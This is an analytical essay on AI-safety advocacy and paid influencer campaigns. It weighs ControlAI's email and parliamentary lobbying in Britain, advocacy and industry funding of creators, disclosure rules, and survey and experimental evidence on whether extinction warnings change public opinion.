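The best evidence on which videos get people to write to legislators is second-hand, from an Effective Altruism Forum comment by someone who had talked to people at ControlAI. Siliconversations, a YouTube channel that covers AI safety, made a video about emailing representatives. By the commenter's account, it led to at least 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, on a video that got far more views but led to many fewer emails.

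A simple formula shows how this can happen:

Emails = views × share of viewers who hear the request × share of those who act

Suppose a general video about AI risk gets a million views and ends by asking viewers to write to their legislators. If 20% of viewers reach the request and 0.5% of those act on it, the video produces 1,000 emails. If a video with 80,000 views repeats the request throughout, so that 90% of viewers hear it and 2.8% of those act, it produces about 2,000. All of these numbers except the 80,000 views are invented, but 80,000 Hours' video on AI 2027 did lose most of its viewers well before the end.

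The commenter similarly explained that Siliconversations was "relentless" about asking viewers to send emails, which was the whole point of the video, whereas a typical video discusses AI risk in general and leaves a link for anyone interested. A specific request also saves viewers from having to work out what to do with their worry.

Differences between the audiences may explain part of the difference. People who follow a small channel about AI safety are probably already worried, while many Rational Animations viewers come for the animation. If so, SciShow's audience wouldn't have sent 45,000 emails (2.5% of 1.8 million) even if Green had spent the whole episode asking for them.

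It also isn't clear how many people sent the 2,000 emails. An American who writes to both senators and a representative sends three messages at once. According to Miotti, about 30,000 people had sent 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by January 2026, an average of more than five each. At that rate, about 375 people would have sent the 2,000 emails, equal to 0.5% of views.

The commenter acknowledged that the Rational Animations video might lead to useful actions later that nobody would trace back to it. Even so, the comparison is an example of what viewer-minutes don't measure. ControlAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving every channel its own link and publishing how many people wrote to legislators per thousand views. Ideally, it would also pay the same channel for two similar videos that make different requests of viewers.

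### How far mail moves legislators

ControlAI's count of messages has since grown to more than 195,000. ControlAI gives this total in its account of its American work but does not make clear whether it includes British messages, which came to a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026.

There is decent evidence that constituents' messages can change votes. In an experiment in Michigan, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill, and contact increased the probability of support by 12%. In a similar experiment in New Hampshire, the increase was 20%.

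These results probably overstate what the same mail would do in a national legislature. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, so each represents roughly 3,500 people, while a British MP represents about 100,000. A dozen letter writers are therefore a much larger share of a New Hampshire member's constituents. The evidence on Congress is weaker and comes mostly from what staff say. In one survey, 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages would be enough to make an undecided member consider doing what the writers asked.

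ControlAI's British mail is well below that level. If supporters spread 10,000 emails evenly over 650 MPs, each MP would get about 15, or roughly one a month. Siliconversations' 2,000 emails would be about three per MP even if all of them had gone to Britain. In the US, about 150,000 messages to 535 members of Congress would average about 280 each, but many of these were probably template messages.

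Congressional staff give template messages less weight because they treat the effort someone puts into writing as a sign of how much that person cares. Far more viewers write when they can use an online form, but each message does less to convince the office that receives it. Template messages already make up as much as 90% of the mail legislators get.

Mail works best on issues where legislators haven't made up their minds, which gives ControlAI one advantage. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a first round of meetings for ControlAI, when most British parliamentarians knew little about AI. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

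### What happened in Parliament

García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, getting the meetings mostly through cold emails and persistent follow-up. The briefings relied on a one-sentence statement from 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. García Martínez showed lawmakers the list of signatories, since a campaigner's own word would carry less weight. Politicians tend to be polite, so the test of a meeting was whether they would then support the campaign in public, and one in three did.

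The fullest account of what followed is an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They acknowledged the conflict of interest and published their work so that others could criticise it.

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's own statement: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. It didn't mention a ban, so a signature doesn't show that a lawmaker supports one.

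ControlAI also credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The debate took place in Grand Committee, where peers don't vote, so it could put pressure on ministers but not change the law. MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025, covering topics from new medicines to cyber-attacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ControlAI doesn't claim credit for that debate, which suggests that some of Parliament's interest would have existed without ControlAI's work.

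The campaign first tried to change the law on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cyber-security bill. The amendment was drafted with ControlAI's input and had 11 other MPs as sponsors. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could have gained the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if AI had contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. They would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

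The government didn't endorse the proposal, according to Computer Weekly, so it had little chance of becoming law. It reached the floor of the Commons on 16 June in a single debate with more than a dozen other new clauses. The opening speeches in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) concern attacks on retailers, reliance on foreign suppliers and sharing data with repressive governments. The bill then went to the Lords.

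In September Sobel introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) that ControlAI had drafted this one itself, and added that bills without government backing seldom become law and often serve to raise awareness. Three days after its introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach, Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

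The letter went further than the earlier statement, but it also came at a good time. That same week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how people outside AI companies had begun to treat extinction warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. This attention may have helped ControlAI collect signatures in September, but it can't explain the 125 signatures collected by May or the March amendment.

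### Letters or meetings?

On its website, in *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI tells visitors that lawmakers support its campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". But Lgonza and the co-author estimate that the emails alone won over only about 5 to 10 of the 125 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings won over nearly half of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign.

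The analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer staff and fewer advantages. Two of the eight counted voters or local councillors, and three were groups that built up their support slowly over years. The other three make the most useful comparison:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
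| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 16 months | 70 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |

ControlAI's ranking is less clear than the analysis suggests, because it depends on which politicians are counted. If only Westminster is counted, ControlAI recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge, and its rate for MPs alone was about 35 a year. Its pace was still impressive, given that it had three people briefing British politicians on a subject most of them had never considered, while the People's Pledge began with a wealthy backer, a sympathetic press and 61% public support.

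The comparison can't separate the effect of constituents' emails from that of meetings, because ControlAI used both at once and no group of similar MPs received only one. The estimate of 5 to 10 supporters covers people who signed because of those emails alone, so it would miss an MP who agreed to a meeting because ten constituents had written and then signed after it. If nearly half of about 160 meetings produced a new supporter, roughly 78 supporters came from meetings, and the other 47 signed without a meeting or before it began. ControlAI's own emails to politicians probably explain many of these 47, but nobody has published a breakdown.

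A rough comparison with the House of Lords suggests that constituents' mail was not the main reason politicians signed. ControlAI's British form directs people to their MPs, and peers have no constituents, so if mail had been the main cause, MPs should have signed far more readily than peers. The two groups signed in almost equal numbers, and the two houses are similar in size. The American campaign also suggests that mail was not the main cause. It sent many more messages than the British one but had only about one member of staff to follow them up, and it has no comparable list of supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but there is no evidence that ControlAI's mail prompted it.

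Mass mail may still influence legislators. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, about 20 times the number of emails ControlAI's British supporters had sent, and more than 100 organisations campaigned alongside them. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI could measure the effect of its own mail by asking supporters in a randomly chosen half of Britain's constituencies to write to their MPs, and then inviting every MP to a briefing. Any difference between the two halves in how many MPs came and signed would be due to the letters.

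Winning over backbenchers also does not necessarily change policy. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters in the 15 months to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, but the government has rejected its main request.

### The criticism of Hank Green's sponsored episode

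The SciShow episode, "We've Lost Control of AI", drew complaints about both its content and its sponsor. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) points out that Green read the 2023 statement almost word for word but left out "extinction", the risk the statement is about. The video's description also left it out, though ControlAI's linked page used the word three times. Viewers who didn't follow the link therefore got a milder warning than the one the experts had signed, whereas Spartz's title about attempted murder exaggerated the danger.

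The essay also accuses Green of confusing this statement with another one signed by Nobel Prize winners, but Green was right. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

A fairer complaint is that ControlAI paid for the whole episode rather than an advertisement within it, so viewers couldn't skip the sponsor's message and still watch the programme.

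Carl Brown, a programmer who makes the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went further and said ControlAI seemed to be acting as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The group had approached him about working together. The essay agrees with him, arguing that strict licences would destroy the free, open models that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. But ControlAI's draft law would forbid those companies to build superintelligence, which counts against the claim that the group is promoting their interests. Rules can still hurt small developers more than large ones, even when that isn't the intent.

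Both critics also share Karl Bode's view that extinction warnings distract people from more immediate problems. ControlAI's policy gives this view some support, since the group declines to back measures that don't address extinction risk, such as a halt to new data centres. A SciShow viewer worried mainly about data centres or jobs would have found a form for writing to legislators about superintelligence instead.

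Green didn't answer these points one by one, but said in a statement quoted by the Inquirer that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts superintelligence would kill everyone. He said he took all these views seriously but leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

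ControlAI paid for a warning from Green, who doubted its central claim. Audience capture can't explain that, and there is no sign that the money changed his mind. The money did help put the warning, and a request to act on it, in front of 1.8 million viewers. Green's unpaid interviews suggest he might well have covered the subject anyway, but without the sponsorship he would have had less reason to send viewers to a campaign group's website.

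## Advocacy groups and industry groups that pay creators

On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a YouTube channel about science, told her viewers that someone had offered her money to warn them that AI would kill people. She had turned it down. She was describing a market that viewers rarely see, in which some groups pay creators to spread fear of AI and others pay them to spread enthusiasm for it. ControlAI's sponsored videos, by contrast, named their sponsor.

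Accounts of the offer to Hossenfelder differ. According to 虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about who makes people anxious about AI, the offer came from a lobbying firm that wouldn't name its client and had already written the script, including which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. The physics blogger 4gravitons writes in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026) that effective altruists were giving YouTubers grants for educational videos about AI's risks and had approached Hossenfelder among others.

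Both could be partly right if a donor had hired an agency. But neither writer quotes the message she received or names a sum. The Huxiu article also argues throughout that money manufactures public anxiety about AI, so its more colourful details need better support.

The difference matters because a grant to explain a subject can leave a creator's opinions alone, whereas a script replaces them. The blogger 4gravitons defends grants by comparing them to the money that foundations and government departments give to children's television. Nobody minds that Sesame Street has sponsors, because it teaches letters and numbers rather than investigating them. The blogger thinks the offer would have been reasonable for other science channels but was wrong for Hossenfelder, because her followers want her own judgement and some of them pay for it through Patreon.

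That distinction is useful but limited when the subject is AI. How a company trains a language model is fairly settled, so a grant to explain it is much like a grant to teach any established subject. But experts dispute whether advanced AI will kill everyone, so a creator who teaches one answer is taking a side, even if they see themselves as an educator.

Hossenfelder also had a good financial reason to refuse. Subscribers who pay for an independent opinion might well leave if they learned that someone else had bought it. But she may simply have found the offer improper.

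### Paying for warnings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, runs the most open of these programmes. FLI's head of communications told The Washington Post that its digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026. FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on the programme.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Digital Media Accelerator* page invites proposals for YouTube series, podcasts, newsletters and daily AI news on TikTok. Creators suggest their own ideas and must disclose FLI's support. FLI prefers people who already have a following, want to raise awareness of AI risk and would cover it regularly. Since September 2026 it has given priority to three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harmful incidents, and the loss of control over advanced systems. The funding therefore appears not to be intended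 for creators who argue that the danger is exaggerated.

FLI's other campaign, Protect What's Human, is closer to conventional political advertising. Huxiu reports that FLI announced it in February 2026 with an initial budget of up to $8 million, aimed at Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina accounted for $1.2 million of television, streaming and social media advertising. The two main advertisements showed farmers, carpenters and young parents, and almost no technology.

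The campaign also recruited creators through a public relations firm called People First. The firm wanted builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, however few followers they had. Creators would follow a common brief, revise their videos if asked, and be paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu treats this as manufacturing public opinion. A teacher may believe everything in the brief, but viewers will probably take the video as evidence of what teachers think. It is weak evidence if the firm recruited only teachers willing to read the brief.

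A funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, makes the case for small creators more openly. Its whole budget would go to people with 10,000 to 100,000 followers, on the grounds that audiences find them authentic and interact with them two to five times as much as with the biggest influencers. It contrasts one perspective reaching a million people with 100 perspectives reaching 100,000 each. That would be 10 million people, but only if every creator had 100,000 followers and all of them watched. The perspectives might also be less varied than might be expected from 100 creators, since one funder would have chosen them all.

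The Frame Fellowship trains creators instead of buying individual videos. Austin Chen of Manifund founded it with a recent graduate who had turned down a six-figure consulting job after reading AI 2027. Chen also worked with Marcus Abramovitch on the study of AI safety YouTubers. According to the graduate's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, more than 150 people applied for the first round and 11 took part, in San Francisco from January to March 2026.

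For those eight weeks, 60% of what the fellows published had to concern AI's effects on society. The rule did not require any particular conclusion, and content about automation at work counted toward the 60% just as content about catastrophe did. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70% women, mostly covers AI and jobs.

The people around the fellows were less varied. Most of the fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and their mentors included Robert Miles and people from Species, AI in Context and Doom Debates, all of which warn about AI. An open-minded newcomer would have heard the best arguments for alarm and perhaps few of the arguments against it.

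The fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, or about three pieces per fellow each week, averaging 27,000 views each. Afterwards 60% of the fellows, or six or seven people, got funding or contracts from groups such as FLI and ControlAI. This second 60% may matter more than the first, because fellows who came away thinking the danger was real had several possible clients, while unconvinced fellows would have had to look elsewhere. There's no sign that anyone pressed a fellow to change an opinion, but a few funders can shape a field of creators by deciding whom to hire next.

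Research groups are building the same skills in-house. The Center for AI Safety, the charity that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, has advertised for a head of video to improve titles, thumbnails and "retention curves" and to form partnerships with creators. Drew Spartz uses the same tools on Species.

### Paying for optimism

Build American AI is a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC, and doesn't have to disclose its donors. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, mainly to argue that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI.

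In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED that some of Build American AI's messages were reaching people through influencers. SM4, a marketing agency working for the group, was offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The agency had made Lorenz that offer, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar ones. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reprints long extracts from her report.

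The sample script had the creator say "I just learned" that China was trying hard to beat the US in AI. The creator would then say that if China succeeded, it might get their children's personal data and take American jobs. The phrase "I just learned" makes a paid message sound like the creator's own discovery.

The agency began with women who post about family life to left-leaning audiences, then looked for political commentators, business figures and men who post about their lifestyles. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Another, who posts about children's sports, explained how AI kept her organised and added that the US should keep building it. Both labelled their posts as advertisements but did not say who had paid for them.

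At the rates Spartz quotes, $5,000 would normally buy a sponsor at least half a million views of a short video, so this was good pay for mid-sized creators. The script was only partly optimistic, since it was meant to make parents worry about China and offered faster American AI as the remedy. Both sides of the AI debate seem to have concluded that frightened parents are persuasive.

### How much the tracking links prove

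Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, has twice investigated whether someone was paying conservative influencers to post about AI. Its evidence was weak the first time and much better the second. Comparing the two investigations shows what it takes to detect a payment that nobody admits to.

The first concerned a Republican bill to let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries, as it can with arms sales. In January 2026, about a dozen influencers attacked the bill within two days, often in the same words. Some blamed Democrats, though every sponsor was a Republican. Two made the same typo, a lowercase L for the capital I in "AI", which usually comes from copying text. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* noted that several of the influencers appeared to have worked on earlier campaigns for Influenceable, a firm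 that had paid influencers $1,000 or more a post to defend using food benefits to buy soda.

Identical typing errors are good evidence of copying, but people also copy talking points without being paid. Model Republic acknowledged that it didn't know whether Influenceable was involved or whether anyone had paid.

The second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* by Philip Dowdell, was published in November and examined links rather than wording. It concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote articles about AI. A reader who clicked on one of their links passed briefly through an intermediate web address before reaching the article. That address contained one code for the influencer and another for the campaign, so whoever ran the campaign could count each influencer's clicks.

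Dowdell connected the address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, in several ways. Many of the links led to pages whose URLs named Urban Legend as the source of the visit, and none named another source without also naming Urban Legend. Links that WIRED had earlier traced to the firm used the same intermediate address. The firm promised influencers a fee for every "conversion", such as a click, sign-up or donation, according to an archived copy of its terms from 2023. One person who had shared more than a hundred of the links also invited followers to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers.

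This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links and decent evidence that it paid the people who posted them, but much weaker evidence of who hired Urban Legend. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. For most of the others, Dowdell inferred the likely beneficiary from the article the influencer was promoting. Several of those articles were favourable to Nvidia, which makes the chips, but a company can benefit from a campaign it didn't pay for. Urban Legend declined to comment.

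Of at least two dozen AI campaigns, only three promoted articles that urged caution about AI. Most either attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on chips and China. The three exceptions suggest that the firm will work for anyone, and that Dowdell didn't leave out results embarrassing to his own side. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, so it has an interest in finding industry money behind its opponents. But it has published the data, and others could use the same method to look for payments from groups that warn about AI.

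Paying per click gives an influencer a different incentive from SM4's flat fee. A creator paid $5,000 a video earns nothing extra by exaggerating and only has to satisfy the agency. At a hypothetical 50 cents a click, an influencer would earn $100 from a dull post that got 200 clicks and $1,000 from an outrageous one that got 2,000. The client chooses the article, but the influencer has good reason to describe it as provocatively as possible.

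Neither side needs to pay for everything it organises. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, examined more than 10,000 tweets from the attacks on AI safety groups that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He found that many came from accounts linked to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, industry-backed political groups and the All-In podcast. Most of the people behind these accounts were promoting their employers' or allies' interests under their own names. He also found that critics with no known ties to the industry posted heavily.

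He had searched for particular lines of attack, so he was bound to find people making them, and a famous resignation would naturally draw a burst of criticism even without coordination. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI. Coxon's own announcement also involved some organisation, though that is different from payment. Friends had helped him edit it and had lined up the first people to share it, according to a CNN interview cited by Huxiu.

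### Comparing the two sides

| Programme | Known money | Control over content | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's accelerator | $100,000 a month planned | Creators propose ideas, FLI sets priority topics | Required |
| Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million for the whole campaign | Common brief and revisions | No rule reported |
| Frame Fellowship | No total reported | 60% of content on AI and society | No rule reported |
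| Build American AI | At least $10 million for all advertising, about $5,000 a video | Sample script and briefing document | Known posts had an ad label but named no sponsor |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Payment per click or action | Client's article to promote | Mostly none |

The industry has far more money for politics as a whole than the safety groups. Leading the Future says it has raised or secured pledges of more than $140 million. But most of that is for elections, and most of FLI's $8 million seems to have gone on conventional advertising. Neither side has published what it spends on creators, and the safety groups could be spending more. If Build American AI spent 5% of a $10 million budget on creators, that $500,000 could buy 100 videos at $5,000 each. FLI's accelerator would spend the same amount in five months.

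Advocacy groups don't consistently give creators more control over the script than industry groups do. FLI's accelerator leaves creators the most control, but its Protect What's Human campaign is much more like Build American AI's, since both hired an agency to find ordinary-looking people and gave them a message. On the present evidence, the two sides do differ on disclosure, because FLI's accelerator requires it and the industry campaigns mostly avoided naming who was paying. However, FLI's rule doesn't prove that all 30 projects followed it.

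Whether recipients already held the view matters most for deciding whether money changes what creators say, but it is also the hardest point to establish. FLI selects people who are already concerned, so its grants mostly enable them to say more of what they think. Urban Legend's influencers were already conservatives, though it's hard to believe that more than 80 of them had long-standing opinions about AI policy. The family influencers SM4 approached are the clearest candidates for a changed message, because they had built their audiences on other subjects. Several of the Frame fellows had also built theirs on other subjects, including one who used to make videos about romance novels, but they had applied to spend eight weeks on AI.

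Nobody seems to have compared what these creators said about AI before and after they were paid. Their posts are public, so a researcher could check whether a mother who praised American AI in April ever mentioned it again. If she didn't, the money bought one video and probably didn't change her opinions.

### What creators have to disclose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the US, expects people who endorse a product to disclose any "material connection" with the seller. This means a payment, gift or relationship that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. The disclosure has to be hard to miss. For an endorsement in a video, a line in the description usually isn't enough, and the FTC warns creators not to assume that a platform's own disclosure label is enough.

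Creators paid to praise a chatbot must therefore tell viewers they were paid, but those paid to argue that Washington should regulate AI, or that AI will kill everyone, probably have no such duty. The FTC enforces a law about commerce, and an opinion on policy isn't a product. Its authority also mainly covers businesses, and FLI, ControlAI and Build American AI are nonprofits.

The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on many paid political advertisements, and campaigns must report what they spend, but its rules don't generally require influencers to tell followers that a campaign paid for a post. Most of those rules wouldn't apply to a message such as "America must win the AI race", because it doesn't mention a candidate. Texas went further in 2024, when its ethics commission began requiring disclosure of paid political posts. The commission's lawyer said the problem was "not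 a hypothetical", because at least one business already made its money from such posts.

The platforms have their own rules, which are broader than the law but harder to enforce. YouTube creators must declare paid promotion, and viewers then see a brief notice at the start of the video, but it doesn't identify who paid. Instagram expects creators to tag the business that paid them. TikTok bans paid political advertising, including political posts by paid creators, so SM4's $5,000 videos may have depended on TikTok treating a message about beating China as patriotic rather than political.

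All of this relies on honesty, since a platform has no record of a bank transfer between an agency and a creator. The Urban Legend campaigns were an exception because the payment system left a trace in every link. X could have found those links at least as easily as Dowdell did.

### Does disclosure change what audiences believe?

Many people don't notice disclosures. In a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, participants read an advertisement that looked like a news story but was labelled as sponsored. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising, and those who did thought less of it. The label's wording made a difference, and so did its position. It worked better in the middle of the page than at the top, where people overlooked it. YouTube's notice appears at the start of a video, where viewers may overlook it too.

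A 2020 review by Martin Eisend and colleagues combined the results of dozens of such experiments. On average, disclosure made people more likely to recognise advertising and somewhat lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. Most of the studies were about ordinary products, and a long-time follower might forgive a favourite creator more readily than a stranger would.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also leave people worse informed. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to reveal this than when they could hide it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning or expected their advice to be discounted. The guessers discounted the advice, but not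 by enough, so their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure. A creator who says "this video is sponsored" could mislead viewers in the same way if saying so makes them willing to read a stronger script.

The research most relevant to Build American AI is a 2015 study of election advertising by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler. It found that an attack on a candidate was more effective when it came from an unknown group than when it came from the rival candidate, but this advantage disappeared when people were told who the group's donors were. A creator's mention of an innocuous name like "Build American AI" might therefore do little to make viewers wary, while "paid for by AI investors" might make them much warier.

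Naming a sponsor also helps people who never notice the label. Because Hank Green disclosed that ControlAI was paying for his SciShow episode, critics could compare it with ControlAI's website and point out what he had left out. The followers of the two mothers on Instagram could find out who was paying only after an agency offered the same deal to a journalist.

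## Do these messages change minds? Experiments and polls

Groups that pay for videos about AI assume viewers will change their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risk, has tested this assumption since 2022 by showing people articles and videos. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, its founder reported an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22% and calculated that the group's media work had converted about 1.8 million people. A conversion rate is the share of people who change their answer to a survey question after seeing a message.

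### Where the 22% came from

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It divided them into seven groups of 50 and showed each group one article or video. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. The Observatory counted people as converted if they added AI to the list or moved it higher. It also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction and how concerned they were. These are the results for six of the seven items:

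| Article or video | Converted | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Economist | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
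| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

In groups of 50, The Economist's lead over the next three items amounts to two people. Its lead over Fox News is just large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it.

The bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Everyone saw a message about AI and then answered the same questions again, so AI would have been on their minds whether or not they believed it. Some would also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

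The claim that the change is "persistent" is harder to defend. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledged that its 2023 study covered only short-term effects. In another post, its director, Otto Barten, put the conversion rate for its own articles at 34% to 50%, "of which about half remains over time". The "half" comes from outside research, cited in an older Observatory report, on newspaper opinion pieces. In that research, 15–20% of readers changed their minds and about half of those changes lasted. Since 22% is half of 44%, the Observatory seems to have measured the immediate change and assumed that half of it would last. The immediate effect in the outside research was also less than half as large as the Observatory's, as one would expect if the Observatory's method inflates its numbers.

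The total of 1.8 million also depends on an uncertain readership figure. At a rate of 22%, it implies about 8 million readers, but the founder said that the view counts came mostly from circulation figures and might be too high. Newspaper subscribers could skip the article, unlike Prolific participants, who were paid to read it. If one subscriber in ten read it, the total would be 180,000.

The surveys show that a short article can get people to connect AI with extinction, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023, only about 12% of participants named AI before reading anything. An earlier round tested a video by PewDiePie, one of YouTube's most popular creators.

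Some researchers don't ask about people's views beforehand, only afterward whether their views have changed. In *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of people said that three minutes of material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, though only 21% said "much more". People are poor judges of how much they have changed, and they may overstate it to be polite to whoever made the material.

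### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Soares was therefore both a co-author of the study and the speaker trying to persuade its participants.

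The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. This 20-point rise is partly a product of the survey's design. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so 40–60% counted as 50% and 60–80% counted as 70%. A few people moving from one range to the next could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

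The changes depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers plausibly moved most because the experts had already heard the arguments, but the groups are tiny. The 60% is nine people, and the 20% is two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a startling argument might decide that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would produce some of this pattern by itself.

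The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. That left little room for the figure to rise, and it reached 96%. Their median answer started at 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. However, the Harvard audience was told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their answers.

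The event had no control group and no later survey, so it can't show what people believed a month afterwards. It still resembles a podcast more than most of the other tests do, because the audience chose to come and listened to about an hour of conversation with a host who pushed back. Doom Debates listeners might well react the same way on the day they hear an episode.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

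In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with much stronger designs. The experiments took place between February and June 2024 and included 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's extinction risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

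Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The effect is modest, but it is much more believable than the Observatory's 48% because it was measured against a control group.

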